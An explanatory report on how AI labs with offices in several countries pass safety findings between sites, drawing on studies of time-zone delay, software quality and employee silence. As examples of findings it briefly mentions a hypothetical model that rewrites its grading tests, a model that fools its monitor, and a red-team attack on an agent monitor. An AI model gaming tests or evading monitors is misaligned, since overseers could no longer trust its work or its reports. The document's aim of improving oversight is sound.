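# How AI labs with several sites share safety findings internally

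## What a safety finding is and where labs work

Frontier labs, such as Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Mistral, are companies that develop the most capable general-purpose AI models. These six employ people in several countries. A site is an office or other place where part of a lab's staff works. Internal sharing of safety findings means getting a warning from the person who first has it to the colleagues who can act on it, which is harder when they work at different sites. For example, a tester in London may learn something on a Friday morning that is relevant to a release that managers in San Francisco have planned for Monday.

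A safety finding is an observation, test result or incident that could change a judgement about whether a model or its safeguards are safe. Safeguards are the filters, monitors and access rules that developers put around a model. A finding need not be proven, so an engineer who sees an odd line in a log has one before she knows the cause. Whether an observation counts as a finding also depends on a judgement that somebody is making, perhaps in another building. People can therefore have a finding without knowing it, because they have never heard of the decision it could affect.

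### Kinds of finding

Evaluation results are the most orderly kind of safety finding. An evaluation is a planned test of what a model can do or tends to do, so it usually has an owner, a date and someone waiting for the result. For example, *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) mentions that Anthropic disclosed a significant leap in the cyber capabilities of its Mythos model before releasing it.

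Other findings are unplanned. In a hypothetical case, engineers training a model to repair software see it rewrite the tests that grade it and leave the faulty code alone. People watching a training run are there to keep it going, so they may treat unexpected behaviour like this as a nuisance to fix. Findings also come from failures in safeguards. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents (models that carry out tasks on their own) and found several new vulnerabilities. A safeguard that nobody switched on is harder to spot than a weak one, because a missing filter produces no alarms, just like a working filter with nothing to catch.

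A pattern of misuse is a finding that becomes visible only across several conversations. Anthropic's Frontier Safety Roadmap describes coordinated attempts to use the company's systems for espionage, and notes that stopping them can require investigating many users and interactions. A near miss is an event that would have caused harm if one more thing had gone wrong. For example, an engineer might discover that an agent had a password to the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) but never used it. *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, includes near misses among the events that may fall below the threshold for a formal report but still matter for safety.

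Finally, a research result can undermine an earlier assurance. Suppose a lab lets its agents work unsupervised because a monitor reads everything they do, and a researcher then shows that a model can consistently fool the monitor. There has been no incident and the model hasn't changed, but the lab has lost its reason for trusting the arrangement. This kind of finding is hard to share because the researcher has to know who relied on the earlier assurance.

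### Seven steps from noticing to confirming

An invented case shows what a finding has to go through. A lab with sites in San Francisco, London and Tokyo plans to release a model in ten days. The decision to release it depends partly on a monitor, a program that reads the model's actions during long tasks and raises an alarm about dangerous ones. An engineer in London who is looking into computing costs notices that the monitor's log always ends after four hours, though some tasks run for nine.

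1. Noticing. The engineer has to see the short log as a possible danger. She works on costs, and may know nothing of the release or of its dependence on the monitor. If so, she files the gap as a billing oddity and the process ends here.

2. Recording. She writes down the model version, the tasks and the point at which the log stops. If she only mentions it over lunch, nobody in San Francisco can look it up, and in a week she will have forgotten which version it was. By January 2027 Anthropic aims to have central records of all its critical AI development activities, with AI analysing them for threats and worrying behaviour. Such records would preserve the short log. They would not by themselves preserve what the engineer thought it meant.

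3. Interpreting. Either the monitor stops watching after four hours, which is serious, or it goes on watching and merely stops writing, which is a small fault. The people who built it can tell the difference, and they are in San Francisco. The engineer may settle for the harmless reading, or wait for certainty until the release has gone out.

4. Sending. She needs an address. Anthropic, on its Transparency Hub, lists three main channels for employees: an emergency system for incidents of potentially harmful use, a general forum for concerns and suggested improvements, and an anonymous channel for possible violations of the company's safety commitments. A gap in a monitor fits none of the three exactly. A cautious employee might well pick the forum, where an urgent warning would stand among proposals that can wait.

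5. Receiving. A message can arrive without anyone taking charge of it. The Forum warns that information fails to reach those who need it when nobody has a clear duty to receive or act on that category, and that a flood of low-value messages without context burdens the recipients. Its subject is exchange across the industry, but a shared inbox inside one company can fail in both ways.

6. Deciding. The monitor team can repair the monitor. Whether to delay the release is a question for someone more senior, who may see only a summary. "Logging fault, fix under way" and "no one watches the model after hour four" describe the same gap, and would probably lead to different decisions.

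7. Confirming. San Francisco repairs the program and closes the ticket. Somebody still has to run a nine-hour task on the version due for release, check that Tokyo is not using an old copy, and tell the engineer in London. She knows what the fault looked like, so she is well placed to see that a repair has missed part of it.

In practice, the process can return to an earlier step, as when a manager asks for another test before deciding. Failures at the early steps also leave the least evidence. An investigator can reconstruct how a manager received a warning and set it aside, but has little to go on when a cost engineer never noticed a warning in the log, so the public record probably overrepresents failures at the later steps.

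### Internal sharing, exchange, reporting and response

All seven steps take place inside one company, but a finding may also have to be shared outside it. The Forum's brief separates three activities that people often confuse. It defines information sharing as a continuing, mostly voluntary, two-way exchange among developers, researchers, governments and civil society. Incident reporting is a formal notice to an authority after an event that meets set criteria, usually because a law or an agreement requires it. Incident response means containing an incident, limiting the damage and recovering, under time pressure and mainly by the developer's own technical, legal and security teams.

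The faulty monitor could involve all four activities. Repairing it and checking the tasks that ran unwatched is response. Notifying a regulator is reporting, which depends on whether the gap meets a legal definition. Warning other developers whose monitors may have the same flaw is exchange between companies. Internal sharing comes before the other three, because if a cost engineer in London knows about the fault and tells no one, the lawyers cannot report it and the security team cannot contain it.

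The Forum's member firms signed a voluntary agreement in March 2025 to share a narrow range of safety information with each other. Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have piloted it; Mistral is not among them. The agreement covers exploitable flaws, threats of unauthorised access to models or manipulation of them, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. Recipients may use what they learn only for the safety and security purposes it lists. Within the receiving lab, the people who handle the agreement still have to pass a competitor's warning to the team with the vulnerable system.

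The Forum also cautions that companies will limit what they share if taking part in voluntary exchange can trigger a duty to report. Staff inside a lab could similarly hold back concerns if they believe that writing one down triggers a legal deadline. This is an inference from companies to employees that the brief does not make.

### Where the labs work

Companies announce their offices but seldom describe the teams in them, so much of the evidence comes from job adverts. An advert shows where a company is willing to place someone, which is weaker evidence than a staff list. In April 2026, Anthropic's *Join our team* page listed jobs in San Francisco, New York, Seattle, London and Sydney. OpenAI advertised jobs in San Francisco, London, Munich, Singapore, Sydney and Tokyo in September, and an earlier list included New York and Stockholm.

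Much of the visible safety research is in San Francisco and London. The job board Inference Jobs listed San Francisco posts for Anthropic red-teamers, who attack the company's own systems to find weaknesses, and for OpenAI researchers in alignment, the effort to make models pursue what their developers intend. Anthropic's London office had more than 200 staff in April 2026, including around 60 AI safety researchers, according to Mobile World Live's *Anthropic unveils large London office expansion* (2026), and Anthropic (2026) was recruiting engineers there to build oversight and intervention mechanisms. OpenAI employed about 200 people in the city, according to RTÉ's *OpenAI to open first permanent London office in 2027*. Only around 30 were researchers in February, according to City AM's *OpenAI backs London with hub expansion and new roles*, but the company has larger plans for London.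 Its statement in Tech.eu's *OpenAI to establish London as biggest research hub outside the US* (2026) gave the city a leading part in evaluation, alignment and reliability work.

Safety work in Dublin is closer to enforcement and law. Anthropic's posts there include a *Content Moderation Specialist* and a *Safety & Security Counsel, EMEA* (2026), a lawyer who advises on misuse, sensitive escalations and security incidents. OpenAI has its EU headquarters in Dublin, with 120 staff in Ireland, and is hiring engineers to build privacy safeguards, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI to create 200 jobs in Dublin* (2026). Anthropic describes its Zurich office as research-focused, and finanzen.ch's *Anthropic-Aktie* (2026) says the team there is working on the further development of Claude, the company's model.

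Most of the newer offices serve customers. When Anthropic (2026) announced its Milan office in May, it gave Italian companies and developers as the reason. Noticia's *Anthropic открывает первый офис в Испании* reports that the company has since added an office in Madrid. In The Business Times' *Anthropic works to bring frontier AI models ‘on soil’ in Singapore*, Chris Ciauri, who runs Anthropic's international business, said its overseas offices usually handle sales, technical support, partner management and public policy. He said the company had no immediate plans for core research in Singapore. Such offices can still produce findings, including failures that appear only in a language such as Tamil, which staff in San Francisco are badly placed to notice. Anthropic has tested its models with Singaporean institutions in English, Mandarin, Malay and Tamil, and has agreed to work with South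 Korea's science ministry on evaluating safety in Korean.

| Lab | Sites | Safety work known there | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | San Francisco (headquarters), New York, Seattle | Red-teaming in San Francisco | Anthropic; Inference Jobs |
| Anthropic | London | About 60 safety researchers; safeguards engineering | Mobile World Live; Anthropic |
| Anthropic | Dublin | Content moderation; legal advice on misuse and incidents | Anthropic; Anthropic |
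| Anthropic | Zurich, Paris, Munich, Milan, Madrid | – | Anthropic; Noticia |
| Anthropic | Tokyo, Seoul, Bengaluru, Sydney, Singapore | Joint testing or evaluation with public bodies in Singapore and South Korea | The Business Times; Anthropic |
| OpenAI | San Francisco (headquarters), New York | Alignment research in San Francisco | OpenAI; Inference Jobs |
| OpenAI | London | Evaluation, alignment and reliability | Tech.eu |
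| OpenAI | Dublin | Privacy engineering | The Irish Times |
| OpenAI | Munich, Stockholm, Singapore, Sydney, Tokyo | – | OpenAI; OpenAI |
| Google DeepMind | London (headquarters); about 2,000 staff in the UK | – | Tech.eu |
| Meta | Menlo Park (headquarters) | – | |
| Microsoft | Redmond (headquarters) | – | |
| Mistral | Paris (headquarters) | – | |

A dash means only that the named sources describe no safety work at the site. The last four rows are far from complete because all four companies have other offices.

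Labs rarely publish where their safety teams are based, and even more rarely publish how long a finding took to get from one team to another. Even for its 2026 incident, OpenAI did not publish where the teams involved were located. Charnock and colleagues want developers to disclose their internal channels for reporting and responding to incidents, but their table of example disclosures has no entry for the location of teams or the time a report takes to reach a decision. Some omissions are deliberate. Anthropic cuts passages from its public roadmap to protect intellectual property and avoid informing attackers about its defences, but gives all full-time employees the whole text. Outsiders therefore cannot calculate how much distance hinders a frontier lab, and have to infer it from other kinds of engineering where researchers could measure the effect.

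Labs' reasons for opening offices in several cities are better documented. One is recruitment. Mark Chen, OpenAI's research chief, cited British talent and universities in Business Recorder's *OpenAI to make London its biggest research hub outside US* (2026). Another is customers. Ciauri told The Straits Times, in *Anthropic to open Singapore office in October*, that a local presence lets the company hire people who know the market. Labs also open offices to be near governments and regulators. Anthropic announced its first Washington office together with an expansion of its public policy team, and OpenAI's European headquarters is in Dublin, inside the EU. Round-the-clock cover is another plausible reason, though it does not appear in these announcements. The closest example is Anthropic's *EMEA Security Operations Coordinator*, a regional post based in London that serves as the main security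 contact for offices including Dublin and Zurich. A lab with staff in San Francisco, London and Tokyo has somebody at work for most of the day, but that person may not have the knowledge or authority to handle a particular finding.

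## Distance in space and in working hours

Geographic distance is separation in space, and temporal distance is separation in working hours. They often occur together, but an office can be far away in one sense and close in the other. Tokyo and Sydney are nearly 8,000 kilometres apart, but their clocks differ by only an hour or two, so an engineer in one city can call a colleague in the other for most of the working day. London and San Francisco are only slightly further apart, but people who work from nine to five in each city normally have no working hours in common.

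Physical distance and different working hours also need different remedies. Flights and good video links help with distance, but not when a colleague is asleep. If someone works a late shift, the sites share more working hours, though staff in London still need to know whom to call in San Francisco.

Researchers usually measure temporal distance by the working hours that two people share. *Working Around the Clock* (Chauvin, Choudhury and Fang, 2024) counts the shared hours in a workday from 8 a.m. to 6 p.m., so two people in the same time zone share ten hours and people ten or more zones apart share none. San Francisco and London share two hours, but they would share none if both offices worked from 9 a.m. to 5 p.m.

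*The Algorithmic Autoregulation Software Development Methodology* (Fabbri, Vieira and colleagues, 2016) summarises a scheme by Carmel, a researcher on global software teams, that covers geographic, temporal and cultural distance. According to Carmel, geographic distance makes communication, coordination and control harder, while temporal distance mainly hampers phone and video calls. The best measurements of these effects come from companies that write software, build telephone networks or extract natural resources.

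### From the next desk to another country

Much of the effect of distance seems to occur within a single building. Thomas Allen found that engineers whose offices were about 30 metres apart communicated almost as rarely as those many miles apart. Herbsleb and Mockus report this result in *An Empirical Study of Speed and Communication in Globally Distributed Software Development* (2003) and add that Kraut and colleagues found something similar among scientists. Allen's work dates back to the 1970s, before email and video calls were common, so the exact figure may no longer hold. If the pattern still holds, moving a colleague to the far end of the corridor reduces casual talk nearly as much as moving her to another city.

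Casual talk matters to safety findings because it is one way people learn which decisions their observations could affect. The London cost engineer with the short monitor log might hear over coffee that a release depends on that monitor, although no document she reads for work mentions it. Herbsleb and Mockus cite a study in which software developers spent an average of 75 minutes a day in unplanned conversation. Such conversation can almost disappear between sites. Herbsleb and Grinter followed a software project shared by several sites and found that coordination problems were much worse between sites, largely because informal communication had broken down. Sites made conflicting assumptions without realising it, which most often caused delay.

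Herbsleb and Mockus then measured the delay in two departments of Lucent, a telecommunications company. One department had sites in Britain, Germany and India, and the other had sites in Ireland and the American Midwest. Both logged each software change as a modification request, with the names of those who asked for it and those who changed the code. Herbsleb and Mockus compared requests that stayed at one site with requests that involved two or more. They used all the changes made between July 1997 and July 1999, which numbered 2,227 in the first department and 4,974 in the second.

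| Department | One site | Two or more sites |
|---|---|---|
| Britain, Germany and India | about 5 days | 12.7 days |
| Ireland and American Midwest | about 7 days | 18 days |

Work that crossed sites took about two and a half times as long in both departments. When Herbsleb and Mockus allowed for the other variables, requests that crossed sites involved more people than the rest, but they were no larger and touched no more parts of the program, so size and complexity don't seem to explain the delay. Requests with more people took longer. Once the researchers accounted for the number of people, the size of the change and similar factors, a second site added no significant delay of its own. They had finished analysing one department before they looked at the other, which makes it less likely that they simply found a model to fit the numbers.

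A survey of the British, German and Indian department suggests where the extra people may come from. Respondents dealt with an average of 16 colleagues a week at their own site and about five at other sites, and found the distant ones harder to identify and reach. Someone who doesn't know the right person in another country will plausibly ask somebody who might, and each extra person adds a wait. Respondents reported about two delays a month from waiting for local colleagues and about two from waiting for distant ones, but the local delays averaged 0.9 days and the distant ones 2.4. They did not report more disagreement about priorities between sites than within them, so conflicting priorities were apparently not the problem. They also said that they helped overloaded colleagues equally at every site but got much less help from those at other sites, which can't both be entirely true.

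Two features of the Lucent study limit what it can show about safety findings. It counted any request involving a second site as distributed, whether the sites were in Britain and Germany, with a one-hour time difference, or in Britain and India, so it cannot separate the effect of distance from the effect of time difference. It also timed each request from the first change to the code, which leaves out any time before someone read the request or started work on it. For a safety warning, that early wait may be the most dangerous part of the delay.

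### Losing an hour in common

Yearly clock changes let researchers separate the effect of working hours from that of distance, because they alter how much two people's working days overlap without moving either person. When American cities put their clocks back in the autumn of 2017, Houston lost an hour of shared working time with Moscow and gained one with Seoul, neither of which changes its clocks. Its overlap with Vancouver stayed the same. Chauvin and colleagues used these shifts to study 12,038 employees, in 48 countries, of a multinational that extracts natural resources. They had records of calendars, calls, chats and emails over 12 weeks, but not of what people said in them. They compared pairs of colleagues who lost overlap with pairs whose overlap did not change.

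Pairs whose overlap shrank after a clock change lost 1.1 hours of it on average, and their live communication (calls, meetings and instant messages) fell by 11%, with a 95% confidence interval of 6.2% to 15.5%. Pairs who gained an hour showed no such fall, which suggests that confusion over meeting times was not the cause. The lost time was about 19% of the average overlap, so communication fell proportionally less than overlap did. Earlier research had suggested a disproportionately large effect. At one software company, a one-hour difference between two sites left four hours a day when they could not reach each other: one in the morning, one in the evening and one for each site's lunch.

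The amount of email did not change significantly, so people did not, on the whole, write more to make up for the talking they had lost. That loss matters most when a finding is hard to interpret. Chauvin and colleagues draw on an established theory that email is good at supplying missing facts, while live talk is better at settling what ambiguous facts mean. For example, it is easy to say in an email where a log stops, but working out whether the monitor has stopped monitoring or only stopped logging could take several emails or one short call.

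Employees saved part of the lost communication by moving it into their mornings and evenings. Live communication outside business hours rose by 31% between bosses and their direct reports and by 30% within teams, but only by 8% between pairs who had neither tie and were not both in nonroutine jobs. Total live communication did not fall significantly between bosses and direct reports, but it fell by about 13% among the less closely connected pairs. This is worrying for safety findings, which often have to pass between people with no standing relationship. The London engineer and the people who built the monitor in San Francisco may never have spoken, and with no boss expecting them to talk, they have little reason to take a call outside working hours.

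Late calls also depend on who can take them. Before the clocks changed, men had 13.9% of their live communication outside business hours and women had 8.8%. The share was 9% in countries that limit the working week to 35 to 39 hours and 32% in countries with no legal limit. When they lost shared working hours, men and women increased their early and late communication by similar amounts.

These figures come from a single company in 2017, and Chauvin and colleagues call for research on firms that use newer tools such as Slack. Labs may well lose less. The experiment also measured the effect of losing about one shared working hour among pairs who had averaged nearly five. Multiplying the 11% figure by eight therefore wouldn't show the effect of the eight-hour difference between London and San Francisco, where nine-to-five schedules don't overlap at all.

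Remote work is roughly the opposite of the clock experiment, because it removes the shared building without changing the clocks. Chauvin and colleagues cite a study of Microsoft employees by Yang and others (2022) to support the claim that remote work often lengthens the working day and adds hours of unscheduled calls. People who can no longer walk over to a colleague's desk may be calling instead. A call works only while the other person is at work, which is another reason to treat distance in space and distance in working hours separately.

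A more recent survey, Looi and Szepan's *Outsourcing in Global Software Development* (2026), is harder to interpret. It covered 80 customers who had hired software vendors abroad. Half had used vendors within five hours of their own time zone, and the other half had used more distant ones. On scales from one to five, customers of the more distant vendors gave higher scores for communication problems (2.98 against 2.15) and trouble with schedules (3.13 against 2.49), and lower scores for quality (2.90 against 3.53).

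Yet the two groups did not differ significantly in how often they met their vendors or in whether they thought the overlap in working hours was sufficient, which is surprising if lost hours caused the problems. For an American company, Argentina and India also differ in more than time zone, and the survey did not take cultural or geographic distance into account. The vendors were separate companies, unlike a lab's own offices. The literature that Looi and Szepan review ends before 2020, so the survey answers may be older than the paper's date suggests. The survey is consistent with the idea that temporal distance does harm, but is weak evidence for it.

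### San Francisco and London: a worked example

None of these studies measured how long a message goes unread before the other office opens, but this is simple to calculate. Suppose a lab has offices in San Francisco and London, both open from nine to five on weekdays. The cities are eight hours apart for most of the year, so London closes just as San Francisco opens. Suppose also that people send findings at random times in their working day, the other office reads them as soon as it opens, and nobody works late.

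A finding sent from London at nine in the morning waits eight hours for the working day to start in San Francisco, and one sent just before five waits almost no time. The average wait is four hours. It is the same on Fridays, because San Francisco's Friday working day has not yet started.

In the other direction, a finding sent when San Francisco opens, at five in the afternoon London time, waits 16 hours until London opens at nine the next morning. One sent when San Francisco closes, at one in the morning London time, waits eight hours. The average wait is 12 hours from Monday to Thursday and 60 hours on Friday, because the weekend adds 48. Over the week, the average is (4 × 12 + 60) ÷ 5 = 21.6 hours.

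A finding from San Francisco waits more than five times as long to be seen in London as one going the other way. Where a lab puts its experts therefore affects how quickly they see findings. OpenAI, for example, plans to give London a leading part in evaluation. If an engineer in San Francisco notices something on a Friday and needs an evaluator in London to look at it, the engineer faces the longest wait of the week.

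Most findings also raise questions. If the San Francisco office receives a warning from London on Tuesday and asks which version of the model it concerns, the sender has already gone home. She answers on Wednesday, and San Francisco reads her reply when it opens that day, 24 hours after it first saw the warning. The time of day at which either office writes makes no difference, because their working hours don't overlap. If San Francisco asks on a Friday, the reply arrives on Monday, 72 hours after the warning. One question therefore adds an average of (4 × 24 + 72) ÷ 5 = 33.6 hours. The average is the same for warnings from San Francisco, but the 72-hour delay affects those sent on a Thursday.

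| Average wait in hours | London to San Francisco | San Francisco to London |
|---|---|---|
| Sent Monday to Thursday | 4 | 12 |
| Sent on Friday | 4 | 60 |
| Average over the week | 4 | 21.6 |
| Average over the week with one question | 37.6 | 55.2 |

A follow-up question can cause a longer delay than the first message, whichever site sends it. Suppose a tester in London learns something on Friday morning about a release that San Francisco has planned for Monday. If she writes at eleven, her colleagues in San Francisco see the message six hours later and have a full day to act on it. But if the manager there has a question and she has already left for the weekend, he gets her answer at nine on Monday, when he may be about to release the model. A fuller first message, with the model version, the test and the reason for concern, might have avoided the weekend's delay.

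A small overlap in working hours would also help. If one person in London worked from eleven to seven, staff in San Francisco could ask questions during their first two hours and get answers the same day. The offices already get a little overlap for short periods in March and autumn, when the gap shrinks to seven hours because Britain and the United States change their clocks on different dates.

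Paging, which rings a particular person's phone at any hour, shortens the delay further. If that person wakes up and understands the affected system, the first wait falls from hours to minutes. The sender is still at work, so she can also answer the recipient's question within minutes. In this example, paging saves on average nearly 38 hours for a finding from London that prompts one question, and about 55 hours for one from San Francisco.

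Waking a colleague removes only the wait. The sender must first decide that the finding justifies the call, and an engineer who thinks she has found a billing oddity will send an email instead. The person who wakes may know nothing about the monitor and have to wake someone else. If a lab has no on-call rota and relies on whoever is willing, the response may be as uneven as late calls were in the natural resources company.

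A third site can shorten some waits. In the northern summer, nine-to-five days in San Francisco, Tokyo and London follow one another without a gap. When San Francisco sends a finding between Monday and Thursday, the Tokyo office opens an average of four hours later and the London office an average of 12 hours later. This helps only if someone in Tokyo can judge the finding. An unexplained gap in a monitor is not routine, and Chauvin and colleagues think that passing work around the world suits routine tasks but may suit nonroutine ones less well.

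Getting everybody together is also harder when sites are on three continents. *The Many Facets of Distance and Space* (Clear, Hussain and MacDonell, 2012) describes a university project with sites in New Zealand, Sweden and the United States, where an attempt at a live session failed because of extreme time differences. Even a shared email list was difficult, because students at the remote sites would have had to set up forwarding from their personal accounts.

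### Kilometres or reporting lines

Distance does not always do visible harm. In *Does Distributed Development Affect Software Quality?*, Bird, Nagappan and colleagues (2009) studied Windows Vista, an operating system that a few thousand Microsoft developers wrote in 59 buildings across Asia, Europe and North America. Vista consists of more than 3,000 binaries (separate files of program code). For each one, the researchers worked out where its developers were based and counted its failures in the six months after release.

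Binaries whose developers worked in different regions had 9.2% more failures than the others. When Bird and colleagues controlled for the number of developers, the difference fell to 4.6% and was no longer statistically significant. They tried five ways of dividing local from distributed work, and with the same adjustment the difference was always below 9% and was significant in only one case. They also checked whether Microsoft had kept the difficult parts in one place, and found that local and distributed binaries hardly differed in size, complexity or dependence on other parts.

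Failures did not rise steadily with distance either. The table compares each group with binaries written mainly in one building.

| Where the developers worked | Difference in failures | After allowing for number of developers |
|---|---|---|
| Different buildings, same cafeteria | +15.1% | +2.6% (not significant) |
| Same campus, different cafeterias | +16.3% | +3.9% |
| Different campuses, same area | +12.6% | +6.3% |
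| Different areas, same continent | +2.6% (not significant) | +8.3% (not significant) |
| Different continents | −5.1% | −3.9% (not significant) |

Before the adjustment, binaries written on different continents had fewer failures than those written in a single building, so distance alone probably does not explain the failures. Failures jumped when the work was split between neighbouring buildings, which loosely fits Allen's observation that talk drops off within a few dozen metres.

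Divisions within the company seem to matter more than distance. Nagappan, Murphy and Basili (2008), in *The Influence of Organizational Structure on Software Quality*, also studied Vista, but looked at who reported to whom. Their measures included the number of organisations within Microsoft that had each contributed at least 10% of the work on a binary, and the level of the lowest-ranking manager whose staff had made more than three-quarters of the edits. They found that these measures identified failure-prone binaries better than the usual technical signs, including complexity, test coverage and the number of bugs before release. Bird and colleagues, whose team included two of the same researchers, concluded that organisational differences were much stronger indicators of quality than geography.

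Microsoft was a good place to compare geographic and organisational separation because its reporting lines crossed borders. Engineers at different sites often had the same direct manager, and the engineers in India did not all report to a single executive there. If each office has its own chief, every message to another site also crosses a reporting line, and a researcher could easily mistake an organisational problem for a geographic one. Even so, the Vista result is a prediction and doesn't prove a cause, because a difficult component may both involve several organisations and fail more often due to its difficulty.

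Other studies have found little harm from distance. Nguyen and colleagues examined IBM's Jazz project, which had five sites around the world, and found only very weak links between the number of sites and the time people took to reply or finish their work. Clear and colleagues note that the Jazz team replied to one another immediately and was building collaboration software, so it may have been unusually good at working apart. A study of FreeBSD, an operating system that volunteers write over the internet, found little or no relationship between how far apart developers were and the density of defects. A mobile phone system that Motorola developed at sites in six countries had fewer defects for its size than the industry average.

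By contrast, Ramasubbu and Balan found that the more dispersed of 42 software projects had lower productivity and quality, though good quality management greatly reduced the effect. Lamersdorf, Münch and colleagues (2010), in *A Rule-based Model for Customized Risk Identification in Distributed Software Development Projects*, cite research in which some project managers saw distance as no problem and others saw it as a major barrier, depending on the maturity of the organisation.

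Microsoft worked hard to prevent distance from causing problems. Experienced employees, most of them originally from India, moved from the head office in Redmond to Hyderabad early in the project. All sites used the same tools and worked towards the same release date, and each component had one clear owner. Teams spoke daily, and the sites took weekly turns staying late or coming in early for calls. Bird and colleagues think these practices helped, but could not show that they caused the result. A lab that opens an office quickly and staffs it with new people has no reason to expect the same result.

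The Vista and Lucent studies also measured different things. Bird and colleagues counted failures after release, not how long the developers took. A divided team could produce equally good software but take longer. For ordinary software, the extra time costs money. But a safety finding may lose its value when the model comes out, so the delays at Lucent are probably the better guide to what can go wrong, even though Vista is the larger and more encouraging case.

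In both studies, however, the number of people involved explains much of the apparent effect of distance. A lab could therefore gain more by reducing the number of people between a finding and the decision about it than by moving everyone to one city. Two teams on the same floor in San Francisco who answer to different executives may exchange warnings less well than a team split between San Francisco and London under one manager. No lab has published the data that would test this. Even with a shared manager, the time difference would still make the London engineer wait a day for the answer to each question unless somebody stayed late or took a call at night.

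## Differences of culture and language

Cultural distance is separation in language, norms or professional habits. A warning can reach the right person during working hours and still fail because the reader takes it less seriously than the writer meant it. Cultural distance is harder to measure than physical distance or shared working hours, partly because "culture" can mean several things. *Distributed Agile Software Development* (Shrivastava and Date, 2010) separates national, organisational, professional and team culture, among others. For safety findings, the most useful distinction is between the norms of a country, the habits of a site and the habits of a profession.

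### Nation, site and profession

People learn national norms, such as whether it is rude to contradict a boss, by growing up in a country. A site's habits develop in one office and can spread to everyone there, wherever they come from. For example, staff in London may repeat a test several times before they tell anyone, while staff in San Francisco post the first odd result in a chat channel. If they don't know about this difference, staff in San Francisco could take silence from London to mean that nothing is wrong, and staff in London could think their colleagues' early posts are careless.

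Professional habits can lead colleagues at the same site to interpret a finding differently. If a monitor log stops after four hours, a security engineer might suspect an intruder, because intruders sometimes delete logs. An alignment researcher might ask whether the model behaves differently once nobody is watching. A product manager might check for customer complaints and move on if there are none. Two security engineers in London and Tokyo could well agree about the log sooner than these three colleagues in San Francisco.

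Differences in site habits, profession and national culture need different remedies. A lab can ask all its sites to report first results in the same way, and it can have a security engineer and an alignment researcher read the same log together, but it can't change what people learned as children. If managers blame nationality for a misunderstanding between security and product staff, they may pay for a course on British culture that doesn't address the cause.

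### Who speaks up

Employee voice means raising a concern, question or idea without being asked. Safety findings depend on it whenever the person who notices something has no duty to look for it, as with the London engineer who was only checking costs. Staying quiet is often easier, because a warning can annoy colleagues, create extra work and call someone's judgement into question. Ng, Van Dyne and Ang (2019) attribute much of this reluctance to a belief that speaking up is futile. They argue that cultural diversity makes employees' views more valuable to a company but also worsens the problem of silence.

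Power distance is how far people accept unequal authority. The best-known scores come from Geert Hofstede, who compared the survey answers of IBM employees in different countries. Britain scores 35, the United States 40, Japan 54, Singapore 74 and India 77. If people who accept unequal authority leave problems to their bosses, a lab should hear fewer unprompted warnings from staff in Singapore than from staff in London.

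Huang, Van de Vliert and Van der Vegt (2005), in *Breaking the Silence Culture*, tested this idea within a single multinational company. In 1997 the company surveyed staff anonymously in their own languages. The researchers analysed answers from 136,018 people in 421 local units across 24 countries, leaving out expatriates from the company's home country. They used 21 questions on subjects such as appraisals, local managers and the company's products, and measured withheld opinions by the share of questions answered "No Opinion", which was an option on every question. The average was 14%, or about three of the 21 questions.

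Staff in countries with larger power distance withheld more opinions, but the link was weak. Power distance explained about 2% more of the variation between units, a marginally significant improvement. Two features of the units explained a further 16%. One was formal involvement, which included quality meetings and team-building programmes. The other was a participative climate, in which staff felt able to challenge the usual way of doing things and speak openly to superiors without fear of reprisal. Conditions within a unit therefore seem to have mattered more than national power distance.

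Where power distance was small, staff withheld fewer opinions in units with more formal involvement, whatever the climate. Where it was large, formal involvement made no significant difference unless the climate was participative. Anthropic's emergency system, general forum and anonymous channel are all formal arrangements. If the pattern holds in labs, the same channels could work in London but go unused in Singapore unless staff there also believe their managers want to hear bad news.

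"No Opinion" is an imperfect measure of silence, since some respondents may really have had no opinion. An anonymous questionnaire also carries much less risk than a signed message to a senior colleague. Huang and colleagues also point out that their results are correlations. A participative climate may encourage staff to speak up, but outspoken staff may also create such a climate.

### Why people stay silent

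A later study, *International Differences in Employee Silence Motives* (Knoll, Götz and colleagues, 2021), covered more countries and asked about silence directly. It surveyed 8,222 employees in 33 countries between 2014 and 2019. Respondents thought of occasions when colleagues or supervisors had acted wrongly, inefficiently or immorally, and rated how often they had kept quiet for each of several reasons. The researchers grouped the reasons into four motives: resignation (the belief that nothing would change), fear of the consequences, a wish to protect others, and self-interest, such as avoiding extra work.

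The respondent's country explained between 5% and 8% of the variation in each motive for silence. Knoll and colleagues used newer power distance scores from GLOBE, an international research programme on leadership and culture. People in countries with larger power distance reported more silence out of resignation and more silence to protect others, but not significantly more out of fear. When the researchers included two other cultural measures in the analysis, only the link with resignation remained significant. They had GLOBE scores for fewer than two-thirds of their samples, so they could easily have missed weaker links.

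Employees who stay silent out of resignation need a different response from those who stay silent out of fear. A promise of anonymity may reassure an employee who fears for her career, but it does little for one who expects managers to ignore her. She needs to see that earlier warnings changed something. If the link between power distance and resignation is real, a lab that receives few reports from an office abroad should tell staff there what came of their last one before it sets up another confidential hotline.

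The table shows results from both studies for countries where Anthropic or OpenAI has offices. The last two columns give average scores on a scale from 1 (never) to 7 (very frequently).

| Country | Hofstede's power distance | "No Opinion" answers | Silence from resignation | Silence from fear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Britain | 35 | 12% | 3.91 | 3.48 |
| Germany | 35 | 12% | 3.52 | 2.96 |
| United States | 40 | 15% | – | – |
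| Italy | 50 | 11% | 3.58 | 2.96 |
| Japan | 54 | 14% | 3.18 | 3.14 |
| Spain | 57 | 11% | 3.48 | 2.95 |
| France | 68 | 14% | 3.96 | 3.56 |
| Singapore | 74 | 18% | – | – |
| India | 77 | 14% | 3.70 | 3.35 |

The second and third columns come from Huang and colleagues. The last two come from Knoll and colleagues, who had no sample from the United States or Singapore.

Singapore fits the expectation, but much of the table doesn't. Americans chose "No Opinion" slightly more often than Indians or Japanese, and British employees reported staying silent out of resignation and fear more than Japanese employees did. Small gaps mean little, because the samples in the later study did not represent whole countries and people in different countries did not use the scale in quite the same way.

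Knoll and colleagues found no support for other stereotypes either. They expected silence to be more common in societies with strong loyalty to family and group, where contradicting someone can embarrass both people, but found no significant link. The Chinese sample had the lowest averages for both resignation and fear, and English-speaking Canadians had the highest average for fear.

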